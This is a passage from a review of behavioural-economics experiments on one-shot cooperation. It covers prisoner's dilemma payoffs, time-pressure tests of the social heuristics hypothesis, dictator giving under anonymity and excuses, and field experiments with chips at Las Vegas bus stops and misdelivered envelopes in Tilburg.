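- **Efficiency**, (*R* − *P*)/*R*, is how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection, as a proportion of the former.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel found that differences in cooperation are best explained by risk in one-shot games and by temptation in games with a fixed number of rounds.

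Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, point out that some of the games in her data are not standard prisoner's dilemmas. In some, a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. In others, a pair earns at least as much in total when one defects and the other cooperates as when both cooperate. When they kept only the 36 standard games out of 73, the estimated effect of risk shrank by four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Because this removed half the data, the result is weak evidence on its own.

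Their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, are better evidence because they varied each measure while holding the other two fixed. In the largest, 1,609 people recruited online each played one of eight games once. Cooperation ranged from 47% to 64%, and only efficiency had a significant effect. Average cooperation rose from about 52% in the four games with an efficiency of 0.2 to 59% in the four with an efficiency of 0.6. In another experiment, the same people played all eight games, and they cooperated less when temptation was higher. Gächter and colleagues suggest that seeing the games side by side drew attention to the temptation. Risk had no significant effect in any of their experiments, perhaps because it matters only to someone who expects her partner to defect, and most such people want to defect anyway.

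In one-shot public goods games, even a higher return on contributions may do little to increase cooperation. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* compared returns of 0.4 and 0.8 in groups of four. The higher return cuts the cost of contributing a token by two thirds and doubles what the others gain from it. Average contributions stayed between 40% and 50% of the endowment. They were 0.7 percentage points lower with the higher return, or 4.7 points higher when the experimenters also halved the endowment, and neither difference was significant. Participants expected others to contribute about the same at both returns, and those who expected more contributed more.

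The two sets of results differ less than they seem to. Full cooperation multiplies everyone's money by 1.6 at the lower return and by 3.2 at the higher one, so efficiency rises from about 0.38 to 0.69. Based on the estimates from the online prisoner's dilemmas, that increase should raise cooperation by only five or six percentage points. Payoffs affected cooperation in these experiments much less than the prospect of future encounters does among practised players.

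Payoffs also can't explain why the online players cooperated so much more than Dal Bó's one-shot players did even in their first game. His payoffs fall within the range of theirs on all three measures. The players themselves differ, though, and students at Nottingham who played the eight games cooperated only 28% to 49% of the time.

### How much each view predicts

A fall this large shows that people respond to the future, but not that they care only about what they can get from it. A shared future also gives each player a reason to expect cooperation from the other, and a conditional cooperator needs that expectation as much as a selfish player does. Cooperation that persists without a future shows that people have some other reason to cooperate only if it is too common to be explained by mistakes. A rate of 5% or 6% among practised players is too low to prove much.

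The fairness view predicts less cooperation without a future than its reputation suggests. In the more favourable of Dal Bó's two games, players get 75 each if both cooperate and 45 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10. Suppose a player strongly dislikes being ahead (*b* = 0.6) and dislikes being behind no more than that (*a* = 0.6). With a cooperator, she values cooperating at 75 and defecting at 100 − 0.6 × 90 = 46, so she is 29 better off cooperating. With a defector, she values cooperating at 10 − 0.6 × 90 = −44 and defecting at 45, so she is 89 worse off cooperating. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least 89/118, or about 75%, likely to cooperate.

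In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, only 40% of people dislike being ahead strongly enough to cooperate, and the rest defect whatever they expect. Once a player has met enough of the others, she can't go on believing there is a 75% chance that her partner will cooperate. The model therefore allows up to 40% cooperation among hopeful newcomers and almost none among experienced players. If people followed a norm of cooperating regardless of what others do, more experienced players would cooperate, but the UCLA results suggest that any such norm has little effect.

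The misplaced reciprocity theory predicts that people will still cooperate often in one-shot games. In the version of Delton's simulation where beliefs evolved, agents cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and 99% of repeated ones. The UCLA students, in their first game, cooperated about two thirds as often when it was one-shot as when it was most likely to continue, which is close to the simulated ratio. By the seventh game, they cooperated one eighth as often. The simulated agents don't learn during their lives, so the theory needs an added account of learning to explain the drop.

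If confusion is the cause, the remainder should be large at first and close to zero after practice. It is the simplest explanation of the fall to 6%, and it also fits the flat response to higher returns in one-time public goods games. It has more trouble with the online prisoner's dilemmas, where participants had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing, and about half still cooperated. (Someone can read a payoff table correctly and still miss that defecting always pays more.)

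| View | Remainder among newcomers | Remainder among practised players |
|---|---|---|
| Internalised fairness (the Fehr-Schmidt formula) | Up to 40% cooperate, if they expect others to | Almost none, unless they meet cooperative partners |
| Misplaced reciprocity | More than half the rate in repeated games | The same, unless people learn |
| Confusion | Large | Close to zero |

Fairness and confusion both predict the same low rate of cooperation among practised players. But if those players then meet a partner who is sure to cooperate, a fair-minded player should start cooperating again, while a selfish player who has worked out the game should not. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test. Their participants cooperated more with people who were certain to cooperate than with bots that were equally certain to, which favours the fairness explanation, but they mostly defected even with those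 people.

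## Whether one-shot cooperation is a habit that wears off

Dal Bó's students in Los Angeles cooperated 26% of the time in their first one-shot game and 6% of the time in their seventh, perhaps because they were losing a habit. In 2012 the psychologist David Rand, with Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, argued in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* that people learn to cooperate in daily life. They mostly deal with relatives, friends and colleagues, who remember how they behave, so cooperating usually benefits them. Eventually they cooperate without working out whether it will, and they do the same in a laboratory, where it costs them money. This is the **social heuristics hypothesis**.

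According to the hypothesis, people learn misplaced reciprocity during their own lifetimes. This can explain why players change with practice, which the evolved version can't do by itself. The hypothesis also implies that habits differ from person to person. According to *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, people apply whatever strategies have generally worked for them before, so someone from a place where cooperators get cheated should bring a selfish habit to the game.

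If one-shot cooperation is a habit, reflection should lower it on average. A player with a cooperative habit who stops to think may keep her money because she notices that nobody can repay her, while a player with a selfish habit has no reason to change her mind. People learned the habit from results, so results should also be able to undo it, and repeated play with anonymous strangers should wear it down even in people who understood the payoffs from the start.

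### Deciding within ten seconds

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the first prediction by hurrying people. In the laboratory, students in groups of four played a one-shot public goods game with $4 each. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who kept to the limits, the hurried students contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

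But about half of the people told to hurry took too long, and the researchers left them out. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Registered Replication Report* that excluding these people can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a third of people are quick by temperament and contribute 70% of their money, while the rest are slow and contribute 55%. If time limits change nobody's behaviour, the average is 60% in both conditions. Once everyone who missed the ten-second limit is excluded, only the quick people remain in the hurried condition, and they average 70%. Nearly everybody remains in the other condition, because almost anyone can wait ten seconds, so the average there is still 60% and hurrying seems to add ten points.

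Researchers can avoid this by also counting the participants who broke the rules. Bouwmeester and colleagues made this their main analysis when 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeated the experiment with 3,596 participants. The laboratories committed to a method in advance, and Rand advised on it. The table shows how much more people contributed when hurried, in percentage points. The middle row comes from Rand's 2016 meta-analysis and covers only the studies that used time pressure.

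| Study | Counting everybody | Counting only those who met the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory experiment (2012) | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Rand's meta-analysis (2016) | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories (2017) | −0.4 | 10.4 |

The original estimate of 8.6 points has a margin of error from −1.8 to 19, so it was never strong evidence. The replication's margin of error runs from −2.6 to 1.9.

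Two thirds of the hurried participants missed the time limit, and including them can understate the effect of hurrying. Even if hurrying affected only the third who met the limit, an average effect of 1.9 points would mean an effect of about five and a half points for them. The others also sped up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried participants took 11 to 16 seconds on average, compared with 22 to 34 seconds for those who had to wait. The two groups contributed about the same amount.

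The hypothesis implies that newcomers should respond most to hurrying, because they still have the habit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues counted only people who had never taken part in a similar study, the hurried ones contributed 2.2 points less than the unhurried ones. Hurrying also had no significantly greater effect in laboratories whose participants were more trusting. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, tested for the same pattern in 1,066 people in Colombia and the United Kingdom. More trusting people cooperated more, but not more intuitively.

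### Tighter limits

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, thought that low compliance had obscured the results of earlier tests, and reported that improved tests supported the hypothesis. They then joined Simon Gächter, one of the economists behind the fairness view, in a much larger study whose results mostly went against the hypothesis.

Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, had 3,653 people play one-shot public goods games in groups of four. Some played the usual game, in which each player has 10 tokens and can contribute them to a common project. Others played a version in which the project already held 40 tokens and each player could take out up to 10. The payoffs are identical, but players cooperate by giving in the first game and by not taking in the second.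 This time participants had a financial incentive to keep to the time limits, and about nine in ten did.

With a ten-second limit, hurrying made no difference in either game. With a five-second limit, hurried players left about six points less in the project when they could take tokens out, but contributed the same when they had to put tokens in. Intuition was therefore more selfish than reflection only in the taking game. The hypothesis got some support in the usual game, where 0.8% of players with five seconds were complete free riders, compared with 4.8% of players who had to wait. However, Isler and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the ten-second study did not show the same pattern.

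They concluded that intuition has small effects that depend on the kind of dilemma, and that strong reciprocity is the main reason people cooperate in one-shot games. They had measured how much each participant expected the others to give and how willing she was to match it, and these two measures together predicted cooperation well. The evidence against a large effect of intuition is better than the evidence for strong reciprocity, because a confused player can look like a conditional cooperator, and only 44% of participants in the usual game could say which choice would earn them the most money.

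Even five seconds may allow some thought, since people could read the instructions at their own pace before the clock started. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, removed that extra time by putting the instructions and the decision on the same screen. In their one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players could transfer any part of their money to a partner, who would receive double. Players who had ten seconds to read and decide transferred a share about 11 percentage points smaller than those who had to think for at least 30 seconds. Capraro and Cococcioni suggest that people need a few moments to see that an unfamiliar game resembles everyday cooperation before they can apply a habit from outside it.

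The hurried players were also more likely to fail the comprehension questions that followed, and excluding everyone who failed left 355 hurried players and 482 unhurried ones. Capraro and Cococcioni calculate that the excluded players would have had to transfer at least 60% of their money to make the result statistically insignificant, while the average transfer was well below half. That seems unlikely, though people who misunderstood the game may not behave like the rest. In a second experiment, they tired people out with a demanding mental task instead of hurrying them, and this had no overall effect on cooperation.

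Learned habits should also grow stronger with age, at least until adulthood. Nava, Margoni and colleagues (2023), in *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, tested 382 people aged 12 to 79. People in their twenties cooperated more when they hurried, while adolescents cooperated more when they reflected, as a learned habit would predict. But hurrying made no difference among people aged 31 to 60, who have had decades of practice and contributed the most. The study averaged fewer than 50 people per combination of age group and time limit, so the pattern may not replicate.

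The first prediction has little support. People may still have cooperative habits, since someone can think for 30 seconds and then do what she usually does. The speed of a decision is therefore not a reliable way to detect those habits.

### Carry-over from one game to the next

A more direct way to test for a habit is to create one. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory spend less than 20 minutes playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. The conditions rewarded cooperation for one group and punished it for the other.

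In both conditions, mutual cooperation paid each player 4, mutual defection paid each 1, and a lone cooperator got nothing. A lone defector got 5 in the first condition and 6 in the second. By the formula in the last section, cooperating can be in a player's interest only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 in the first condition and (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4 in the second. Peysakhovich and Rand set the chance at 7/8 in the first and 1/8 in the second. As they expected, most players in the first condition learned to cooperate and most in the second learned to defect. Players in the second condition started with more money so that they would not enter the next stage poorer.

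Everyone then played several one-shot games with new partners and got no feedback between games. What players had experienced in the first stage did not affect the payoffs in these games, but it still affected how they behaved.

| One-shot decision | After conditions that rewarded cooperation | After conditions that punished it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators' gifts | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Trustees' returns | 33.7% | 22.1% |
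| Dictators' gifts, online experiment | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The players who came from cooperative conditions also expected more from others, which could explain why they contributed more in a public goods game. Those expectations can't explain the dictators' gifts, because recipients make no decisions. The dictators might still have thought that their recipients, who had also played in the first stage, were generous and deserved a gift. The online experiment, with 237 Americans, mostly rules this out, because the recipients had not played in the first stage and the dictators knew it.

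The experiment has no neutral group, so it doesn't show whether the good conditions made people more generous or the bad conditions made them less so. The usual average gift of 28% suggests that the bad conditions reduced generosity. Dictators from cooperative conditions gave about that much or a little less, as if they had arrived with a cooperative habit, while the others gave much less. But this compares different groups of people, and the laboratory experiment had only three sessions of each kind. Within each session, people had been reacting to one another.

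Peysakhovich and Rand also gave people three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The carry-over was large among those who got at least one wrong and not statistically detectable among those who got all three right. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as evidence that the first stage changed people's intuitions and that reflective people overrode them. But only 31 people got all three right, and they may have understood the new games better rather than thought harder about them.

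In a second experiment, with 122 people, those whose first stage had encouraged cooperation paid more to punish someone who had been selfish towards another person. Since people who give generously are not especially likely to punish, Peysakhovich and Rand argue that the first stage had instilled a norm and not merely a habit of giving. But 20 minutes among cooperators may instead have raised people's expectations, so that selfishness annoyed them more.

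### How long it lasts

Peysakhovich and Rand did not measure how long the carry-over lasts, but they describe two experiments, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, that give some idea. Players first met conditions in which cooperation could benefit them, and then conditions in which it could not. Cooperation fell sharply at the switch, then declined over later rounds to almost nothing. Habits formed outside the laboratory may last longer, because daily life keeps rewarding cooperation between one experiment and the next.

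The best evidence on the second prediction would therefore come from people who return to the laboratory many times. *Longitudinal Evidence that Experience with Anonymous Interactions Reduces Intuitive Cooperation* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people across several sessions. Participants became less cooperative in games where cooperating could not benefit them, but stayed just as cooperative in games where it could. Because the study compares each person with her earlier self, it avoids the selection problem in the time-pressure studies.

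Unilateral giving fell too, and disappointment with free riders or confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain that. This supports the habit explanation, but others are possible. People may give at first to protect their reputations, and believe the promise of anonymity only after several sessions. Or they may feel after a few sessions that they have done their share, as a regular donor to a charity might.

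### Between a motive and a calculation

A habit that lasts for a while without reward falls between the two original explanations. Three women might each give a stranger $3 out of $10 for different reasons. The first thinks sharing is right. The second isn't quite convinced that the stranger can't repay her. The third shares out of habit, because sharing has always worked out well for her, and doesn't think about repayment.

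When she shares, the third woman is like the first, because she doesn't expect a reward. In the long run she is more like the second, because she has the habit only because sharing benefited her, and she will lose it if sharing stops benefiting her for long enough. Experimenters can't distinguish her from the first woman in a single session, however well they protect her anonymity.

The three women differ in what would make them stop giving. The second should stop as soon as she is convinced that she can't be repaid, while the third would also need experience. The first should carry on despite both, though she may give less if she gets tired of being asked. The online dictators gave 27% to people who they had been told could do nothing for them, which is evidence against the second woman as the typical player, unless they doubted what the experimenters said. McAuliffe's results are evidence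 against the first, but only if giving would have kept falling.

An experiment could settle whether giving is a habit that wears off by having people play the dictator game anonymously over dozens of sessions, with a random half attending only the first and last. If the regular players' gifts level off well above zero, some people have a motive to give that doesn't depend on reward. If their gifts fall to nothing while the other group keeps giving, the giving was a habit. The regular players should then also be tested in an unfamiliar setting, such as an anonymous choice outside the laboratory, because they may have learned only that sharing goes unrewarded in laboratories and still share everywhere else.

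## Dictator giving under privacy and with excuses

The dictator game is hard to misunderstand, and the recipient can neither repay nor punish the dictator. She may still give because she cares about the recipient, dislikes thinking of herself as unfair, or worries about what the experimenter will think. Experimenters have tried to tell these motives apart by hiding the dictator's choice and by giving her an excuse to keep the money. Excuses have reduced giving much more consistently than privacy has.

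### What dictators give

In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of dictator games from 131 papers. He found that dictators gave 28.3% of the sum on average and that 64% gave something, as Flage (2024) reports in *Taking games*. Those who gave something therefore gave about 44% on average.

Few people give the average amount. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, gathered raw data on 15,016 dictators and found that gifts to another participant again averaged 28% but clustered at nothing and at half. When the recipient was a charity, dictators gave 48% on average, and a substantial number gave everything. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to another participant and 10.9 points more to a charity. The typical study of gifts to another participant had only a 9% chance of detecting the 2.3-point gap, so a single experiment that finds no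 effect on giving is weak evidence against a small one.

Dictators give a slightly smaller proportion of the money when there is more to divide, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay. Whether they earned the money seems to matter more. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) combined earned money with high stakes and complete anonymity, and 97% of dictators kept everything. In an earlier experiment that the study built on, anonymity alone did not stop giving, and about 40% of dictators shared unearned money.

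### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

That earlier work came from a group of economists who suspected that dictators give to please the experimenter. A student may think that the experimenter won't invite a greedy person back, or she may simply not want him to think her greedy. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, therefore devised a double-blind procedure:

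1. One student in the first room volunteered to be a paid monitor and handed each of 14 dictators an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two held twenty blank slips.
2. Each dictator opened her envelope inside a large cardboard box. She pocketed any ten items, bills or slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope.
3. The monitor carried the envelopes to a second room and gave one to each recipient.

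The returned envelopes all felt equally thick. A recipient who found only paper inside could not tell whether the dictator had kept the money or had never been given any.

Of the 36 dictators who had money, about two thirds left nothing and 84% left nothing or $1. Two left half and one left $9. In the ordinary $10 game Hoffman and colleagues used for comparison, 79% of dictators had given something and 20% had given half. They concluded that people give mainly out of concern for what others think. They considered the 11% who left $3 or more a better estimate of how many people value fairness privately. A later paper, *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999), again reported that more than 60% of dictators in double-blind games kept everything, and this time nobody gave half.

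Besides privacy, the procedure gave dictators an excuse, because the empty envelopes let a disappointed recipient blame bad luck. To test whether this mattered, Hoffman and colleagues ran a version without empty envelopes or a student monitor, and the gifts were not significantly different. They could not so easily rule out that dictators took the elaborate secrecy as a hint. Someone who has to open an envelope inside a box may conclude that the experimenter expects her to do something she would want to hide.

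Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, directly tested whether being observed by the experimenter affects gifts and found no evidence that it does. They think differences in the written instructions explain why giving varies so much between experiments. Hoffman and colleagues' own results show how much instructions can matter. When they described the dictator as a seller who had earned her position in a quiz, only 4% of dictators gave $4 and none gave $5, although the experimenter could see every choice.

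Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, made the same change in privacy in three common games and found no significant effect in any of them. Fehr had a stake in the result, as the leading defender of the fairness view, but it agrees with the direct test Bolton and colleagues ran on the dictator game. Neither study rules out a small effect, but together they make it unlikely that privacy alone caused a drop in giving as large as the one Hoffman and colleagues found.

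Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators decided how much to give out of all the money available in the session, and paid little attention to how much was available in each game. This explains why proposers seemed purely selfish in an earlier impunity experiment, where they chose between an equal split of $4 and a split that favoured themselves. Every proposer took the larger share in each of the last five rounds, but the smaller shares were $1.80, $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20, so each proposer still left $5 out of $20. That is a quarter of the money and close to the average dictator's gift.

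### Pictures of eyes

If people in the laboratory vaguely sense that somebody may find out what they gave, a reminder of being watched might increase giving. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that dictators were more likely to give when a pair of stylised eyes appeared on their computer screens. The result appealed to people who see one-shot generosity as misplaced reciprocity, because it suggested that generosity responds to cues the giver knows are irrelevant.

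The finding that images of eyes make people more generous has not held up. In 2017 Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses of the experiments, one of how much people gave and one of whether they gave at all, and neither found an increase in generosity. Flage also mentions an English experiment with 80 participants in which an image of eyes made no significant difference to how much dictators took. This weakens the theory of misplaced reciprocity only a little, because a drawing of eyes is poor evidence that anybody is watching, and a mind that responds to evidence has good reason to ignore it.

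### Letting dictators take

In an ordinary dictator game, the most selfish choice is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money from the recipient. All players received $5, and dictators received another $5 that they could share. In one version, dictators could also take $1 of the recipient's money, and in another they could take up to $5. In a final version, all players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. The experimenters told them that dictators had earned $10 and recipients $5.

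| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

The number of givers halved when dictators could also take $1. This shouldn't happen if a dictator cares only about how much each person ends up with, because an option she doesn't use shouldn't influence her. If she would rather give $1 than nothing, she should still prefer that when she could also take $1. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the number of givers shouldn't change, because a dictator who dislikes being ahead enough to give wants to close the gap whatever else she could do.

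Some people who would have given in the standard game may have taken instead, but that does not explain the whole fall in the share of givers. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar and about 20 (43%) neither gave nor took, whereas only 29% gave nothing in the standard game. If people simply ranked the outcomes, adding the option to take could not make doing nothing more popular. The comparison between 43% and 29% is shaky, because only 24 people played the standard game, but the fall in the share of givers is statistically significant.

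The economist Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar effect when he let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis, however, reported that the option to take had no significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated his analysis and confirmed most of it, but traced the null result on taking to an error in how the option was coded. They estimated that the option reduces giving by a significant and sizeable amount.

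Having to take the money can also make dictators more generous. In a taking game, the recipient starts with the whole sum and the dictator decides how much to remove, so the possible outcomes are the same as in the standard game. Flage combined 39 such experiments and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% when the dictators started with it. In one experiment that he reviews, most dictators chose to play a giving game over a taking game with identical payoffs, and gave up a substantial part of their money to do so. People apparently think it is worse to take than to fail to give. Giving nothing therefore looks acceptable when the dictator could have taken money instead, but keeping everything looks worse when she has to take it from the recipient.

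The dictators who had sorted mail also seem to have followed a rule that everybody should keep what they had worked for. Two thirds of them neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything, significantly fewer than when the money was a windfall. Purely selfish people would have taken $5 no matter who had earned it. So people who refuse to share earned money are not necessarily selfish.

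### Paying to leave

In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes had dictators decide how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave instead. If a dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game. About a third of dictators took the $9.

A dictator who cares only about how much money she and other people get should not accept this offer. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, leaving gives her a utility of 9 − 9*b*. She would get 10 − 10*b* by keeping everything, which is better whenever *b* is below 1, and 9 − 8*b* by giving $1, which is better whenever *b* is above zero. At least one of these choices is therefore better than leaving for every value of *b* the formula allows.

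Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson later asked dictators for the smallest payment they would accept to leave the game. The average was 82% of the sum they had to divide. Many people evidently prefer to avoid deciding whether to share, even if the recipient then gets nothing.

### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave dictators a choice between two outcomes. Under option A, the dictator got $6 and the recipient got $1. Under option B, each got $5. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B.

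Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, which were still $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew there was an even chance that the recipient's payoffs were reversed, so that A would give him $5 and B would give him $1. They could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. More than four in ten did not click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the original game, fewer than 40% of dictators chose B.

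A dictator who cares about the recipient has good reason to click and see the recipient's payoffs. Suppose her *b* is 0.6. If the payoffs are as in the original game, A is worth 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 to her and B is worth 5. If the recipient's payoffs are reversed, A is better for both players. Clicking therefore lets her avoid a loss of 2 half the time, or $1 on average, at no cost. A selfish dictator has no reason to click, but she should also have chosen A when she could see the payoffs. The results suggest that many people chose B in the original game only because they knew A would leave the recipient with less.

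Some of those who didn't click may have been passive. Zachary Grossman tested this in 2014 by changing what happened if a dictator did nothing. When dictators had to click to learn the payoffs, 45% remained ignorant. That fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to avoid the information. People do use ignorance as an excuse, but they rarely do so when they have to act to stay ignorant.

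The basic finding has held up in later experiments. In a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues found that 40% of people avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied the information. This effect is smaller than in the original experiment but still substantial.

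### The wish to think well of oneself

One explanation for most of these results is that people want to see themselves as fair, or at least not plainly unfair, and will pay a moderate amount to do so. A dictator judges her choice by what else she could have done. If she can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish option, and it is hard for her to see it any other way. If she could also have taken $5 from the recipient, she can see keeping her own money as restraint. If she does not know what the recipient will get, she can tell herself that he will probably be fine.

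List describes this in terms of a moral cost. A dictator takes money if it is worth more to her than the discomfort of taking it. If the discomfort is the same whatever the amount, anyone who would take $1 would also take $5, but some people would take $5 and not $1. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when that was allowed as took $1 when that was the limit. List adds that people seem to feel a separate discomfort about giving nothing when they can give but not take.

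This account also explains why people would give out of a budget for the whole session. Someone who gives to feel decent will feel decent once she has given a reasonable amount, however it is divided. A dictator who cares about each recipient should want to treat them alike, but when Bolton and colleagues had dictators divide a gift among several recipients, the dictators showed little tendency to do so.

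Self-image explains the experiment on leaving less well. Dana, Cain and Dawes ran a second version in which the recipient would never find out about the game, whether or not the dictator left. Hardly anybody paid to leave. If dictators were protecting their opinion of themselves, they should have been just as willing to pay in this version, because keeping the $10 would have been just as selfish. They seem to have minded what an anonymous stranger would think on receiving nothing. This is closer to guilt about disappointing someone, which a later section discusses.

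Excuses may work in two ways, by helping a dictator think well of herself and by changing what she thinks other people expect. Most of the experiments change both. List leans towards the second explanation. In the standard game, he argues, an authority figure hands a student some money and then asks whether she wants to share it, which implies that she should. Adding an option to take money removes that implication.

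### Whether such a motive is internalised

A dictator who gives in complete privacy to avoid feeling mean seems to have an internalised motive, since she expects no reward or penalty from anyone else. She would feel mean only if she accepted a standard of fairness and thought she had fallen short of it. The bad feeling shouldn't count as a penalty, because then no motive could be internalised. An honest person who feels bad about lying, for example, still has an internalised commitment to honesty.

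The argument against this is that an honest person also takes some trouble to find out whether what she says is true. Someone who has internalised a concern for fairness should likewise want to know what her choice will do to the other person, especially when she can find out for free. A person who avoids finding out cares about her own record. She has internalised a rule against being knowingly unfair, and she can follow it even when her choice leaves a stranger with less.

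The first argument is right about where the pressure to give comes from. The dictator can feel it with nobody watching, and neither reputation nor repayment explains it as a present motive. The second is right that this pressure makes her generous when she faces a plain choice between sharing and not sharing, and much less so when she doesn't. It is therefore risky to treat a dictator's gift as a measure of how she will treat strangers elsewhere, because few situations outside the laboratory present the choice so plainly.

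People's sensitivity to excuses is a clue to where their concern for fairness may have come from. Others judge us partly by what we knew and what alternatives we had, and they usually forgive us if we didn't know. If people came to care about fairness because it protected their reputations, whether over generations or during childhood, they would have needed to avoid only the unfairness that others would blame them for. Their private standards would then have the same loopholes as public ones. This fits the theory of misplaced reciprocity, but a group could also teach such a standard directly, since most moral codes treat harm done knowingly as worse.

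Not everyone uses these loopholes. In the meta-analysis, 60% of people looked at the information. Five of List's 50 dictators gave money away when they could have taken $5, and about a third of the dictators with unmarked envelopes left at least a dollar, even though the recipient might have blamed bad luck if they hadn't. Some of these people may have misjudged the situation or had unusually demanding consciences, but they are more likely to care about the recipient than the 64% who give something in an ordinary dictator game.

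## Anonymous giving and honesty outside the laboratory

Participants in laboratory dictator games know they are in an experiment, even when nobody can find out what they gave. The psychologist Robert Kurzban, who co-wrote one of the studies that used computer partners, points out in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* that anyone carrying cash could share it with a stranger in the street, but says he rarely does. He suspects that participants with only one decision to make feel odd about doing nothing and going home with the money.

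To test anonymous giving and honesty outside the laboratory, researchers have to run experiments on people who don't know they are taking part. In one such experiment nobody shared any money, while in others at least half the people gave it up. The difference seems to depend largely on whose money it was.

### Twenty dollars at a bus stop

Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, used two actors to test people waiting alone at bus stops in Las Vegas. One actor stood near the stop and turned his back to take a phone call. The other hurried past, said he was late for his ride to the airport, and offered the person waiting $20 in casino chips. Chips made the story believable because they are of little use to somebody leaving Las Vegas. With some people, the second actor added that they could "split it with that guy however you want". The first actor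 then wandered back, and the person had about 30 seconds to share before the researchers explained the experiment.

A third group, recruited at the same bus stops, knew about the experiment. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the procedure. While the researcher's back was turned, each person divided $20 in real chips between an envelope marked "KEEP" and one marked "GIVE", then added fake chips so that the envelopes felt alike. An assistant would later hand the contents of the "GIVE" envelope to a random person at a bus stop.

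None of the 60 people who didn't know about the experiment gave away a single chip. Most of those who knew gave something, as dictators usually do. If 5% of people who didn't know were willing to share, a group of 60 would include no givers less than one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably below 5%. Kurzban concludes that, if the method measures how much dictator giving comes from knowing about the experiment, all of it does, though he warns against making too much of one study.

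The warning is needed because the groups differed in more than what they knew. The researcher had told people in the third group about a recipient, and they could give by moving chips into an envelope. The others had to interrupt a stranger who had seen nothing, explain where the chips came from and persuade him to take some. Two readers of a 2013 post on Decision Science News made this objection, and one added that walking up to strangers in Las Vegas with money is likely to arouse suspicion.

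A LessWrong reader suggested a better design, in which both people at the stop say they want the chips, and the man in a hurry gives them all to one and tells him he can share. The other person would then have a claim to some of the chips, and nobody would have to start a conversation. But the person holding the chips might share to avoid a confrontation, since he would be facing someone who knew about them.

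### Letters for somebody else

Jan Stoop, an economist in Rotterdam, kept the task the same and varied what people knew. Stoop (2013), in *From the lab to the field*, gave 320 people in the Dutch city of Tilburg a transparent, stamped envelope containing two €5 notes and a card thanking a university volunteer for his help. The volunteer's name and address were on the front. There were four groups of 80:

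- Students received the envelope in a laboratory.
- Residents who had come to the city hall to renew a passport or identity card received it in a laboratory.
- Other residents recruited at the city hall took it home with the instructions.
- Households found it in their mailbox, postmarked, as if the postman had made a mistake.

The students, the residents in the laboratory and the residents at home knew they were in an experiment, and a double-blind procedure kept their choices anonymous. The households in the fourth group did not know. Everyone who wanted to pass on the money had to post or deliver the envelope. Roughly half of each group sent on the full €10. Among the first 40 people in each group, envelopes containing money arrived from 23 students, 17 residents in the laboratory, 16 residents at home and 20 households, according to Stoop's 2012 working paper.

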